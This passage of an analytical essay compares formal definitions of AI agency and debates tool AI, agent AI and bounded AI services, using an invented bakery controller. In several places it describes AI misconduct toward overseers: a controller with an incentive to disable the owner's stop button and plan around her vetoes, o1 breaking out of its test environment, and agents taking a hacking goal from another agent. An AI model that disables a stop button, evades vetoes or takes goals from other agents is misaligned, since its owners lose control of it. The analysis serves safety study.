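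The observer has to decide how to weigh simplicity. One natural prior favours shorter programs, but a device program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising computing time as well, which counts against such devices. Because this could make everything look like an agent, they also suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. These adjustments are sensible, but they are part of the observer's model and provide no information about the system.

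### Adapting to different consequences

If we compare explanations of a system using only what it actually does, we can mistake luck for agency. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

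Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for choosing left. The two figures swap if the cheese is instead on the left with a probability of 0.9. They also swap if the cheese stays put but more ice makes the mouse slip with a probability of 0.75, since it should then aim left to end up on the right.

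The procedure for finding agents generalises this:

1. List the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on the others.
2. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed. Give the system a chance to learn of the change, for instance through repeated trials, and see whether its way of choosing changes.
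3. To find out what it values for its own sake, cut a variable off from its effects. If getting the cheese no longer depends on position, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. It still responds to the location of the cheese in the original set-up, and no further variable explains that response.
4. Cut the choice itself off from its effects. If the system then stops responding, it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences.

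A variable that passes the last step is a decision, and the variable it serves is a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies both correctly under assumptions that include every agent choosing optimally after each change. Real agents, such as bakery managers, don't meet that assumption. The procedure also requires experiments that alter mechanisms one by one, which are much easier to run in software than in a working business.

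Under this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Likewise, a system trained by reward is generally not an agent once its policy is frozen, although the training process is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

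Retraining can also make a system adapt to things that nobody meant it to influence. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from data on past users. If people's reactions to recommendations shape those data, the recommender's policy still depends on how people can be influenced. The same could happen to the retrained scheduler. If tired staff skip their breaks without recording the time, a rota that tires them will appear to increase the number of loaves sold per hour, and the Sunday refit will favour it.

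### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, go back to prediction, but they give a degree instead of a choice between two labels. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, one picks a decision and a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For every level of competence, one then constructs the most random policy that performs at that level, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal. The score is the accuracy of the best-fitting policy minus the accuracy of pure guessing. For a single decision,

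MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *s* is the situation, *d* is the option the system takes and *n* is the number of options. The model policy π_β(*d* | *s*) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of *d*). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably.

Suppose a mouse on a floor without ice goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also predicts 80 per cent, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable.

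Doubling every utility leaves the measure's score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because the cheese's location predicts both mice's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would distinguish the two.

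MEG compares a goal only with random choice, like the first calculation in the bakery example, which did not yet include the rival rule about kinds of bread. A lookup table that always gives the best plan scores exactly as high as a planner that works out the best plan every morning. A high score is therefore evidence that a goal predicts the system's behaviour well, but not that anything inside the system represents the goal.

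In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal and measured policies that were optimal for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the task got easier, because more policies would do well at it by accident. The score stayed high when they used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted them better than the true one. Similarly, a scheduler that fills every order in a quiet month provides little evidence that filling orders is its goal.

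Calculating MEG also requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, so the bakery's records would not be enough without a simulator or live experiments. The choice of variables matters even more, because any system that behaves deterministically is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. For the orchestrator, one would instead measure goal-directedness towards deliveries, waste or hours worked. If it were pursuing something that nobody had thought to include, its score could be misleadingly low.

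### A necessary condition based on information processing

Not everyone accepts behaviour as the place to look. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that outward performance can mislead, and classify systems by how they transform what they receive. *I* is the input, *R* the response and ε random noise:

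| Class | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The system scales its input and has no memory |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | The system may have memory, but its transformation T is fixed |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | The transformation changes in response to the system's own output |

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that belonging to Class III is not enough. Their example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. An ordinary memristor belongs to Class II. In simulations, they added a mechanism that slowly adjusts the device's sensitivity according to its past activity, and its response drifted over time while the ordinary memristor's settled down. The modified memristor belongs to Class III and adapts, but it has no aims and does not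 even learn.

The classes are less distinct than they appear from the equations. On/off thermostats are given as examples of both Class I and Class II. Kagan and colleagues also leave a mathematical difficulty unresolved. Since the updating rule G is fixed, one can treat the changing transformation T as another item in the system's memory, which makes a Class III system a Class II system with a larger memory. The retrained scheduler therefore belongs to Class III if an engineer regards its table as its rule, but to Class II if she regards the table as stored data and the refitting program as the rule.

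### Where the system ends

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues generalise from such cases, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. They argue that each of the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others proposed, such as being distinct from one's environment, holds only relative to a frame.

The clearest example is where the line is drawn between system and environment. The fixed-rule scheduler alone is a table that never changes, but a system that also includes the engineer who maintains the table adapts to whatever she notices. The retrained scheduler's classification depends on whether the system includes the Sunday program.

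Drawing the boundary of a system more widely can also merge several agents into one. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning program made up of an actor, which follows a critic's advice, and the critic, which tries to predict rewards accurately. A detailed model has two agents, neither of which has the reward itself as its utility. A coarser but equally accurate model has one agent that pursues the reward. An orchestrator made up of a planning model, a checking program and a team of assistants could have the same structure, so an inspector who examined the parts separately might find none that was trying to raise the bakery's output.

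Agency can depend on a frame of reference and still be an objective feature of a system. Kagan and colleagues disagree, arguing that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. But a train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and it is still a fact that the train is doing 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Similarly, once people agree on a boundary and a list of variables, it is a fact whether the scheduler adapts when the ovens change. Frame-dependence does rule out a verdict on the scheduler with no boundary stated, but the hierarchy of classes does not supply such a verdict either.

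Some writers on AI safety go further and deny that agency is a natural kind, meaning a category that exists regardless of anybody's interests, as gold does. They treat "agent" as a convenient summary of other facts, such as how a system maintains its boundary, models itself and processes information. This summary works well for people but may work badly for machines.

By itself, the Bayesian example gives the sceptics little support. The probability of an agent fell by half with no change in the scheduler, but a doctor also becomes less sure of measles when she thinks of another disease that would explain the rash, and that doesn't make measles any less real. The sceptics' better argument is that measles and the other disease are different conditions, whereas Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described both as an agent and as a device, so further evidence shows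 only which description is more economical. A defender can still answer that biologists rely on many categories because they are useful, and that agency may be natural enough by that standard.

Passing one of these tests does not show that a system will turn into the single-minded maximiser of economic theory. The dispute matters in practice because someone who believes that all agents share one nature may expect that it will. A scheduler that changes its plans when an oven fails has shown that it adapts to oven failures, but its response to being shut down would have to be tested separately.

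### Verdicts on the three schedulers

The following verdicts apply the definitions to cases that their inventors did not discuss.

| Definition | Fixed-rule scheduler | Retrained scheduler | Language-model orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | The bakery optimises, as far as the table covers the disturbance | The bakery optimises and may slowly learn to recover from new disturbances | The bakery optimises, if the model finds ways round disturbances |
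| Orseau and colleagues | Probably a device, if the table is short | Probably an agent, unless a device model includes the refitting program | Agent, if a few goals predict its varied actions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent without its engineer | Agent together with its refitting program | Agent, if it changes its plans on learning that its actions have different effects |
| MacDermott and colleagues | High score, if the table picks the best plans | Score rises as its choices improve | Score depends on the outcomes and instructions included |
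| Kagan and colleagues | Fails the condition | Meets the condition, if the refitting program counts as part of the system | Unclear, as its notes could count as memory or as a changed rule |

The definitions differ most on the fixed-rule scheduler. It can have a top MEG score and still not be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because a good table of rules behaves exactly like a planner until conditions change in a way its author did not foresee. MEG is more useful for predicting tomorrow's schedule under familiar conditions. The adaptation test matters more for loss of control, since the owner's attempts to restrain a controller change what its actions achieve. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a human can override, and find that it will generally do worse if it ignores how the overriding works. An agent in their sense would therefore plan around the owner's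 vetoes, while the fixed table would keep proposing late shifts for her to reject.

The orchestrator is the hardest to classify. Its weights are as fixed as those of a frozen policy, which Kenton and colleagues generally don't count as an agent. But they also remark that it is easy to tell a human in words that an action has new consequences, and the same is true of a language model. If the owner writes that the van has broken down and the orchestrator switches to bicycle couriers, it has adapted without retraining. Someone could still describe this as a fixed rule responding to a new input, so whether the orchestrator counts as an agent again depends on which variables are chosen.

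### Why the tests cannot identify who chose the goal

Imagine two bakeries, each with a controller that maximises loaves sold per hour. In the first, the owner chose that measure in January. In the second, the controller chose it that month after comparing several measures, and an engineer then removed its ability to reconsider. From February onwards, the two controllers run the same program on the same data. Only the second has ever done level 4 work, but every test in the table must now give both the same result, because each test depends on behaviour, responses to change or internal processing, and these no longer differ.

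If a controller can still revise its measure, an experimenter could treat the choice of measure as a decision and apply the procedure of Kenton and colleagues to it. If the controller dropped returning customers from its measure when they stopped being profitable, that would be evidence that it selects measures for the sake of profit. Profit would then be the utility, but the procedure still could not show whether the owner or the controller chose it.

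The tests also have trouble telling a subgoal from a final goal. If a model of the bakery includes loaves sold but leaves out the profit they bring, the procedure labels loaves sold as the utility. MEG has a related limit. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A scheduler that affects profit only through loaves sold and hours worked will appear at least as goal-directed towards loaves and hours as towards profit, even if its owner installed it only to make money.

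Shared goals create a different problem. Kenton and colleagues consider a human and a robot assistant with the same utility, and their procedure wrongly attributes all the decisions to a single agent. It could also merge a bakery owner with a controller that shares the owner's goal, and would then not show which of them set the goal and which adopted it.

Varying the instructions gets closer to an answer. MacDermott and colleagues note that, when a system receives its goal as an instruction, the measure fully captures its goal-directedness only if the instruction is among the variables. If the owner types "cut waste" one week and "fill every order" the next, and the results follow, the orchestrator is evidently taking its goal from the instruction. This doesn't show who wrote the instruction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, rejects the idea that goals always belong to the human operator,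 and cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent. An assistant program in the bakery could likewise respond in the same way to an order from the orchestrator as to one from the owner. To find out where the order came from, an investigator would need a record of who wrote each instruction and who had permission to change the measure.

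## The argument that running a workflow requires setting goals

No test of a finished system can identify who chose its goal. One argument from the nature of management is that anyone who runs a whole production process has to decide what other people should aim at, so an AI system that takes over this role also takes over those decisions. The argument is based on how managers delegate, interpret instructions and measure results.

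### Delegation, incomplete instructions and measurement

A controller that doesn't do all the work itself has to instruct people or other machines. If it tells a robot arm to move 40 centimetres to the left, it has specified a movement without setting a goal. But people and capable machines are useful because they need less detail than that, and the more discretion they have, the more their instructions have to describe an outcome. For example, the controller can tell a baker to have 300 rolls ready by six o'clock and let her decide how. Having the rolls ready is then a goal for the baker, and a subgoal for the controller because it serves the day's deliveries.

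The owner's instructions also leave some decisions to the controller. Suppose she tells it to supply twelve cafés at a profit, and any combination of five batch sizes, four delivery routes and three staff rotas would achieve this. The controller then has to choose among sixty plans. She could specify the batch size, route and rota herself, but then she would still be running the bakery. Her instructions leave even more undecided when conditions change, for example if the van breaks down and she hasn't said what to do.

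The controller also needs a proxy measure to judge the work by, and at level 4 on the bakery scale it chooses that measure itself. Workers who know what the controller counts will adjust their work to it, and so will machines, so if the controller chooses the measure badly, it gives them all a poor goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes specification gaming, in which an AI system maximises its objective in unexpected ways that technically satisfy its instructions but violate the intentions behind them.

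### A target for returned loaves

A hypothetical bakery supplies shops that can return unsold loaves. Each loaf costs $1 to bake and sells for $3, and the owner has told the controller to maximise the bakery's margin. The controller is choosing between two targets for the staff. If it tells them to maximise output, they bake 1,000 loaves and 12 per cent are returned. If it tells them to limit returns, they bake 900 and 2 per cent are returned.

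| Target for staff | Baked | Returned | Sold | Revenue | Baking cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise output | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | $2,640 | $1,000 | $1,640 |
| Limit returns | 900 | 18 | 882 | $2,646 | $900 | $1,746 |

The controller picks the limit on returns because it earns $106 more. Of that, $100 comes from baking fewer loaves and $6 from selling two more. The staff now have an aim that neither they nor the owner chose, while the controller's final goal, the margin, has not changed.

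This shows that a system can set goals for other people while somebody else fixes its final goal. Even a very narrow system can set such goals. A program of a few lines could try each target for a week and keep the one with the higher margin, without understanding bread, staff or shops.

In this example, the controller has only set a subgoal for the staff, as a branch manager does when she sets sales targets for a company whose purpose she had no say in. The example does not prove that the controller has chosen the bakery's purpose or could choose it, and it provides no evidence that the controller would defend its target if the owner objected.

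Even so, the choice of subgoal can affect people in ways that matter to them. If the owner has always given returned bread to a shelter, the shelter would get 120 loaves under the output target and 18 under the limit on returns. By choosing the subgoal, the controller in effect decides how much bread the shelter gets. The owner never instructed it about this because there had always been bread left over.

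The new target can also fail by the controller's own measure. Staff who believe that only returns count could bake 500 loaves, sell every one and earn just $1,000. A controller that tracks the margin would then have reason to change the target. If the owner had instead told it to minimise returns, the same day would get the best possible score, because no loaves were returned.

### Software that only advises

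An owner might try to keep such choices for herself by letting the software recommend plans but never carry them out. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2012. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was criticising an institute that worked on making AI agents safe. He contrasted two kinds of program:

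- A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results and the alternatives.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver who would prefer another route. He believed that practically all existing software could run this way, and that people should expect general AI to as well.

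The proposal offers some protection against unwanted actions but much less against unwanted goals, because the tool and the agent make the same calculation. In the bakery, that calculation includes comparing maximising output with limiting returns. A tool would list the limit on returns first, with a margin of $1,746, and the owner would still have to think of the shelter herself. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites a similar worry from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who points out that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people or present the suggestion in the most attractive light.

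Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, examined the summary more closely in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a program that explains plans has to model its user and choose explanations by their effect on her beliefs. A complete explanation may be useless to her, because the full reason for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search through billions of move sequences. If designers reward the program for explanations that people accept, or for forecasts that come true, they give it another target that it can hit in unintended ways. A bakery adviser scored on its forecasts might predict that rye bread won't sell. The owner then stops baking rye, none is sold, and the forecast is correct. Such problems are serious when the adviser is far more capable than its user, but a bakery owner comparing two rows of figures can check them herself.

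Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person's permission. Factory robots move by themselves instead of displaying suggestions to human workers. In his view, human advice usually costs too much or adds too little to be worth including. Designers could still add a request for approval to many of these programs, as Karnofsky might reply, but most users would find the result worse.

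### The cost of waiting for approval

Gwern bases an economic argument on this delay, using Amdahl's law from computing, which holds that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. If the bakery controller needs ten minutes to draw up a plan and the owner needs ten to approve it, the process takes 20 minutes. Software ten times faster cuts this to 11 minutes, and even instantaneous software could only cut it to ten, so the owner's share of the total time grows as the software gets faster. Without the approval step, software ten times faster would finish in one minute.

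How much a delay for human approval matters depends on the business. In high-frequency trading, programs place orders within fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for approval could not compete. Gwern is not very surprised by the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital, since a firm with few people overseeing its programs may struggle to diagnose a fault before its losses mount. A bakery that plans tomorrow's batches tonight loses nothing by waiting ten minutes for the owner to check the plan. Pressure to remove her from the process would have to come from the cost of her time or from competition with other automated firms.

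People can also become less useful at checking a program's decisions. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is good evidence that human approval can eventually make a decision worse. But chess has a fixed definition of winning. In the bakery, the owner knows what the business is for, including her wish to supply the shelter, and better planning software doesn't automatically have that information. The chess example is therefore a stronger argument for removing people from the choice of means than from the choice of ends.

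Gwern also argues that agents will learn better than tools because they can choose their data, decide how long to compute and run their own experiments, while tools learn only from the data they receive. For example, AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting moves from human games of Go, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

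Many of the actions in this argument take place inside the computer, such as selecting the next training example or adjusting a neural network's design. A firm could allow all of these and still require the owner's signature on every flour order. The argument gives developers a good reason to let systems direct their own learning, but it is a much weaker reason for the owner to let a system direct her staff.

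### How tools become agents in use

Even Karnofsky's example, Google Maps, is hard to classify. Gwern observes that Google tests changes to its maps on users in order to increase usage. Drivers follow the directions, traffic patterns change, and the new patterns enter the program's data. Gwern suggests that the whole arrangement is a "secret agent", pursuing website traffic and advertising revenue through a map that looks like a tool. Whether Google Maps counts as an agent depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The route planner alone only suggests routes, but the larger system that includes Google's testing can change its behaviour so that drivers use it more.

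YouTube deliberately moved from prediction to control. It replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning and could account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the project's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The change is an obvious improvement for a company that wants people to keep watching, but it also means that recommendations now serve partly to change what viewers will watch later.

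Turning a planner into an agent can also be technically simple. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* describes telling a planning tool to keep proposing actions that make a goal more likely, and to carry them out. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post had seen the same progression in everyday automation. He would write a program to answer a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible. He said that learning to do this without creating a mess had taken long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises.

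Two further arguments suggest that this could happen without a deliberate decision by the developer. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan should consider all its user's resources. The tool is itself one of the most valuable, so the best plan may involve using it as an agent, though the user would still have to accept that plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to a book about AI risk, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers want. It cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its environment to fix a faulty test. The incident shows initiative in choosing means, but not how strong the general tendency is.

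Karnofsky's expectation that AI would mostly remain in tool mode has not held up well. AISafety.info cites OpenAI's Operator, which types and clicks in a web browser, and a similar feature for Anthropic's Claude. His safety proposal doesn't depend on that forecast, since an approval step can still prevent harm even if most firms don't use one. The arguments for agents also don't show that an agent will choose its own final goal, because a planner running in a loop can still be pursuing the goal that a person typed in.

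### Goal-completeness

Another argument is that one kind of system, able to pursue almost any goal, will replace separate narrow controllers. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* defines a goal-complete AI as one that takes an arbitrary goal as input and produces actions that effectively steer the future towards it. The name comes from Turing-completeness, a machine's ability to run any program. Early video games such as Breakout had their own special circuits. Manufacturers later switched to general-purpose chips with a program for each game, and now even electric toothbrushes contain such chips. According to the post, AI developers will likewise come to use one general system for many different goals.

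The analogy is less precise than it sounds. One reader objected that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no method of optimisation does better than random action when averaged over every possible goal. The post's author replied that Turing-completeness is similar, since most possible programs produce useless output. That is a reasonable answer, because businesses don't care about most possible goals, such as putting every atom in the universe in a particular place. But goal-completeness then means being good at a broad range of goals that people care about, and there is no exact point at which a system qualifies.

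A computer engineer made a more practical objection in the discussion of the post, arguing that general-purpose chips replaced special circuits because they were cheap and reliable, and that AI has yet to meet that standard. The engineer described choosing a microcontroller, a simple chip, over a $5 Raspberry Pi computer wherever possible, because the microcontroller was more reliable and $3 cheaper. By this reasoning, engineers would make a smaller model from a general AI, restrict its inputs and freeze its weights before letting it control a machine.

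They would also add backstops. The engineer had examined a water heater with a thermal fuse that cuts the power if the microcontroller leaves the heating element on. The engineer had also worked on a self-driving product in which a microcontroller could take control from the AI model under certain conditions. The post's author answered that the heater's designer would probably have included a fuse even with a simpler circuit, and that a goal-complete AI should be at least as reliable as a narrow one in the same job.

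The engineer's view is more convincing for water heaters and other products that have fixed tasks and are dangerous when they fail. The tasks involved in running a business change, so a simple controller may be cheap but unable to do the job. The disagreement is also smaller than it appears, because a microcontroller is itself a general-purpose chip that a fixed program restricts to one use, much as permissions can limit a broadly capable model to one job.

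Whichever prediction proves right, a goal-complete system receives its goal as an input, and being able to pursue any final goal does not imply being able to choose one.

### Whether full workflow control needs general AI

A sceptic can object that no narrow system could run a whole production loop. Machines already do much of the physical work in factories, but designing a product or managing a business requires general knowledge and the ability to invent new plans. If so, a system that could run the whole loop would be general AI, and nobody would need to ask whether a narrow one can set goals.

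In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Gwern quotes, Nick Bostrom makes a related argument about the economy. He considers it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every useful task. Even if programmers could do it, some tasks would change and new ones would appear before the programmers finished. Software that could discover and learn new tasks across many fields would need general intelligence.

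A single firm has far fewer tasks than an economy, and a controller doesn't need to know how to do every task it assigns. A bakery manager who can't drive can still employ a driver. The controller could give recipe design to a person or another AI system, then judge the result by sales and tastings. In Eric Drexler's rival model of bounded AI services, many specialised systems could do the work together. But someone still has to recognise when a task has changed, and sales figures may reveal a bad recipe too late.

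The exceptions are likely to be the hardest part to automate. If the controller can handle 99 per cent of 400 decisions a day, the owner still has to deal with the other four, which might include a hygiene inspection or a quarrel between bakers. Replacing her completely could require something close to general AI. Setting subgoals for a large workforce doesn't require that generality, because the controller can choose the target for returns while she still handles those four decisions.

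In *AI Autonomous Governance Factory* (2026), Wei proposed a much more complete production loop, in which an AI system would run a factory without human intervention in production decisions and govern its own objectives, rules, boundaries and risks. A general-purpose line would make prototypes and build specialised machines, and a second line would use those machines for mass production. Wei reports no experiment, simulation or prototype of the factory.

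The AI would have less control over objectives than the description suggests. It would monitor quantities such as yield and energy use, look for causes when they missed their targets, and draw up corrections. A separate rule system would block unsafe plans, with safety ranked first, followed by quality, efficiency and cost. A human would review major decisions such as safety shutdowns, and people would still set strategic objectives. On the bakery scale, this is mostly level 3 work, with some at level 4 if the AI may also revise its targets, and none at level 5.

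Wei proposes giving the AI authority in stages. At first, it would have to write correct control programs for at least 80 per cent of standard production scenarios. Engineers would then review its proposals until they could approve more than 85 per cent directly, with no accidents from AI design defects for three months. Later, they would reduce their interventions to below 5 per cent. Finally, the AI would have to take products from prototype to mass production for six months without human intervention. Wei argues that factories are easier to automate than driving because a factory is a controlled space with fewer kinds of surprises.

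That is a fair answer to the sceptic for a production line. But the proposal leaves factory management, warehousing, logistics and energy supply for later. Wei regards adding them as ordinary engineering, although the sceptic expects a narrow system to fail at management. The design also relies on large language models, so a working factory would show what a general system could do in a narrow job. Wei accepts that people would continue to make the decisions, with AI assistance, if these models never become reliable enough. A factory that builds its own machines could also spread a defect from one line to the other without an outside supplier to catch it, so Wei wants external auditors to check the machines.

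### Instrumental convergence and bounded aims

The power-seeking argument that Uuk and colleagues summarise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same subgoals useful. If the argument applies to workflow controllers, some of the subgoals they set could threaten the owner's control.

In another passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom applies the idea to software with a limited task. The program has a set time to find a solution that is sufficiently likely to satisfy the user. If the program is capable enough, it might find a plan that starts by acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it, so a deadline alone does not rule out dangerous subgoals.

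The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates two claims within this argument. The first, the convergent instrumental value thesis, is that power is a useful means to a wide range of goals. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that superintelligent agents will pursue such means. The difference matters for a controller with a bounded aim, because power can be useful for achieving that aim even if the controller never pursues it.

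Suppose the bakery controller's only aim is to fill tomorrow's order, worth $1,746, at the lowest cost. It has a 95 per cent chance of success with its present equipment. Renting another oven for $200 would raise this to 99 per cent, but the increase is worth only about $70 (0.04 × $1,746), so the controller should not rent it. If $200 paid for a month's rental and the bakery had 30 such orders in that month, the gain would be about $2,095 and renting would make sense. A bounded aim can therefore make extra resources less useful, provided that the controller takes their cost into account and the aim does end.

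Preventing the owner from interfering can be much cheaper. If her stop button adds two percentage points to the risk of failure, disabling it would be worth about $35 to the controller, so a controller that counts only the order and its expenses should disable the button if doing so costs nothing. Asking for a 95 per cent chance of success, instead of the highest possible chance, would remove that incentive here because the controller already meets the requirement. But the incentive would return if a broken mixer reduced the chance to 94 per cent. The owner needs a separate rule against interfering with the button, or a measure of success that does not penalise the controller when she stops the work.

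In this example, Gallow's claim about usefulness holds even when the goal lasts only a day. Whether the controller would try to disable the button depends on what it can represent and do. A narrow scheduler that chooses only batch sizes, delivery routes and rotas cannot form a plan to disable the button, even if doing so would help. A language-model orchestrator with access to the bakery's computers might be able to. If the owner replaces the scheduler with the orchestrator and gives it the same order to fill, she increases the risk of interference without changing the goal.

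## The argument that bounded AI services need no agent

A firm that wants an orchestrator's abilities without the risk of interference could split the work among many AI systems and give each one a small job that ends. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, developed this approach into a general model of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues that a large enough collection of such systems could do everything people want from general AI without the parts or the whole needing aims of their own. If he is right, AI systems could run whole workflows and leave the choice of final goals to people.

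### Services that build other services

In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The service is bounded if it delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, where the system receives a sentence, returns it in another language, and is then finished. A bounded task can still call for very broad knowledge. A translator would do better if it knew more about history, chemistry and human motives, but this knowledge would give it nothing further to do once it had translated the sentence.

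General intelligence usually implies an ability to acquire new abilities, and Drexler treats developing them as one more service. Suppose a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan. Development services could interpret the request, ask for clarification, propose designs, train and test a system, and improve it after release. This doesn't require the development systems to modify themselves or the scan reader to be able to build anything. People learn and act with the same brain, but AI developers can pool the experience of thousands of self-driving cars, train a new version centrally and send it out as a fixed program.

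The argument assumes that advances in AI will let people automate every human task step by step. That includes the parts of AI research that people still do, so services could gradually take over this research too. Better AI would then speed up the development of better AI, with no single system that rewrites itself. In *Comments on CAIS*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier career, when he promoted nanotechnology as a precise form of manufacturing, not as machines that copy themselves.

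To explain how a collection of services could cover every task, Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, and a program sends each new task to a nearby service. AI systems already represent words, images and products as lists of numbers, and the same technique could match tasks to services.

Suppose the bakery receives a photograph of a handwritten order. The task has the vector (0.6, 0.8), where the first number stands for language and the second for vision. A translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A service that reads text in images, at (0.28, 0.96), scores 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 0.94, so it receives the task. Real vectors have tens to thousands of coordinates. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, a development service builds a new service to fill it, which takes longer and costs more than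 using an existing one.

### Agents as one product among many

Drexler accepts that people could build AGI agents, meaning unified systems that improve themselves and pursue goals in the world, but he sees little practical reason to do so. People value AI for jobs such as driving cars, proving theorems or designing spacecraft, and none of these requires every ability. An agent that did all of them would still need the abilities for each, and combining them makes the engineering harder and hides parts that people could otherwise test separately. Some services, such as a system that drives a car, would still be agents, but they would be stable products with limited tasks.

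This argument about incentives has an exception. Someone who just wants more money has a use for a system that will earn it by any available means and without supervision. With a set of separate services, that person would still have to think of the schemes. Drexler grants that people may build agents to maximise money, and considers these a particularly difficult problem. He also expects that someone will build AGI, because it is a long-standing dream, unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that capable services will come first and provide the advice and security needed to deal with such agents. In a 2023 retrospective, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he acknowledged that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably, in the world he anticipates.

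### How services would run a large project

Some projects are too large for anyone to specify fully. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. Those instructions do not rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to hand over cancer research as a single task. The work consists of modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals, allocating money and treating patients, and a different system could do each. The law already requires people to approve experiments on patients, so human approval is already part of the work.

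He describes the division of labour in most detail for engineering design. The following steps apply his scheme to an invented case in which the bakery's owner wants a plant that bakes 20,000 loaves a night.

1. A conversational service talks with the owner, looks at her sketches and asks about anything she has left out, such as how much noise the neighbours will tolerate.
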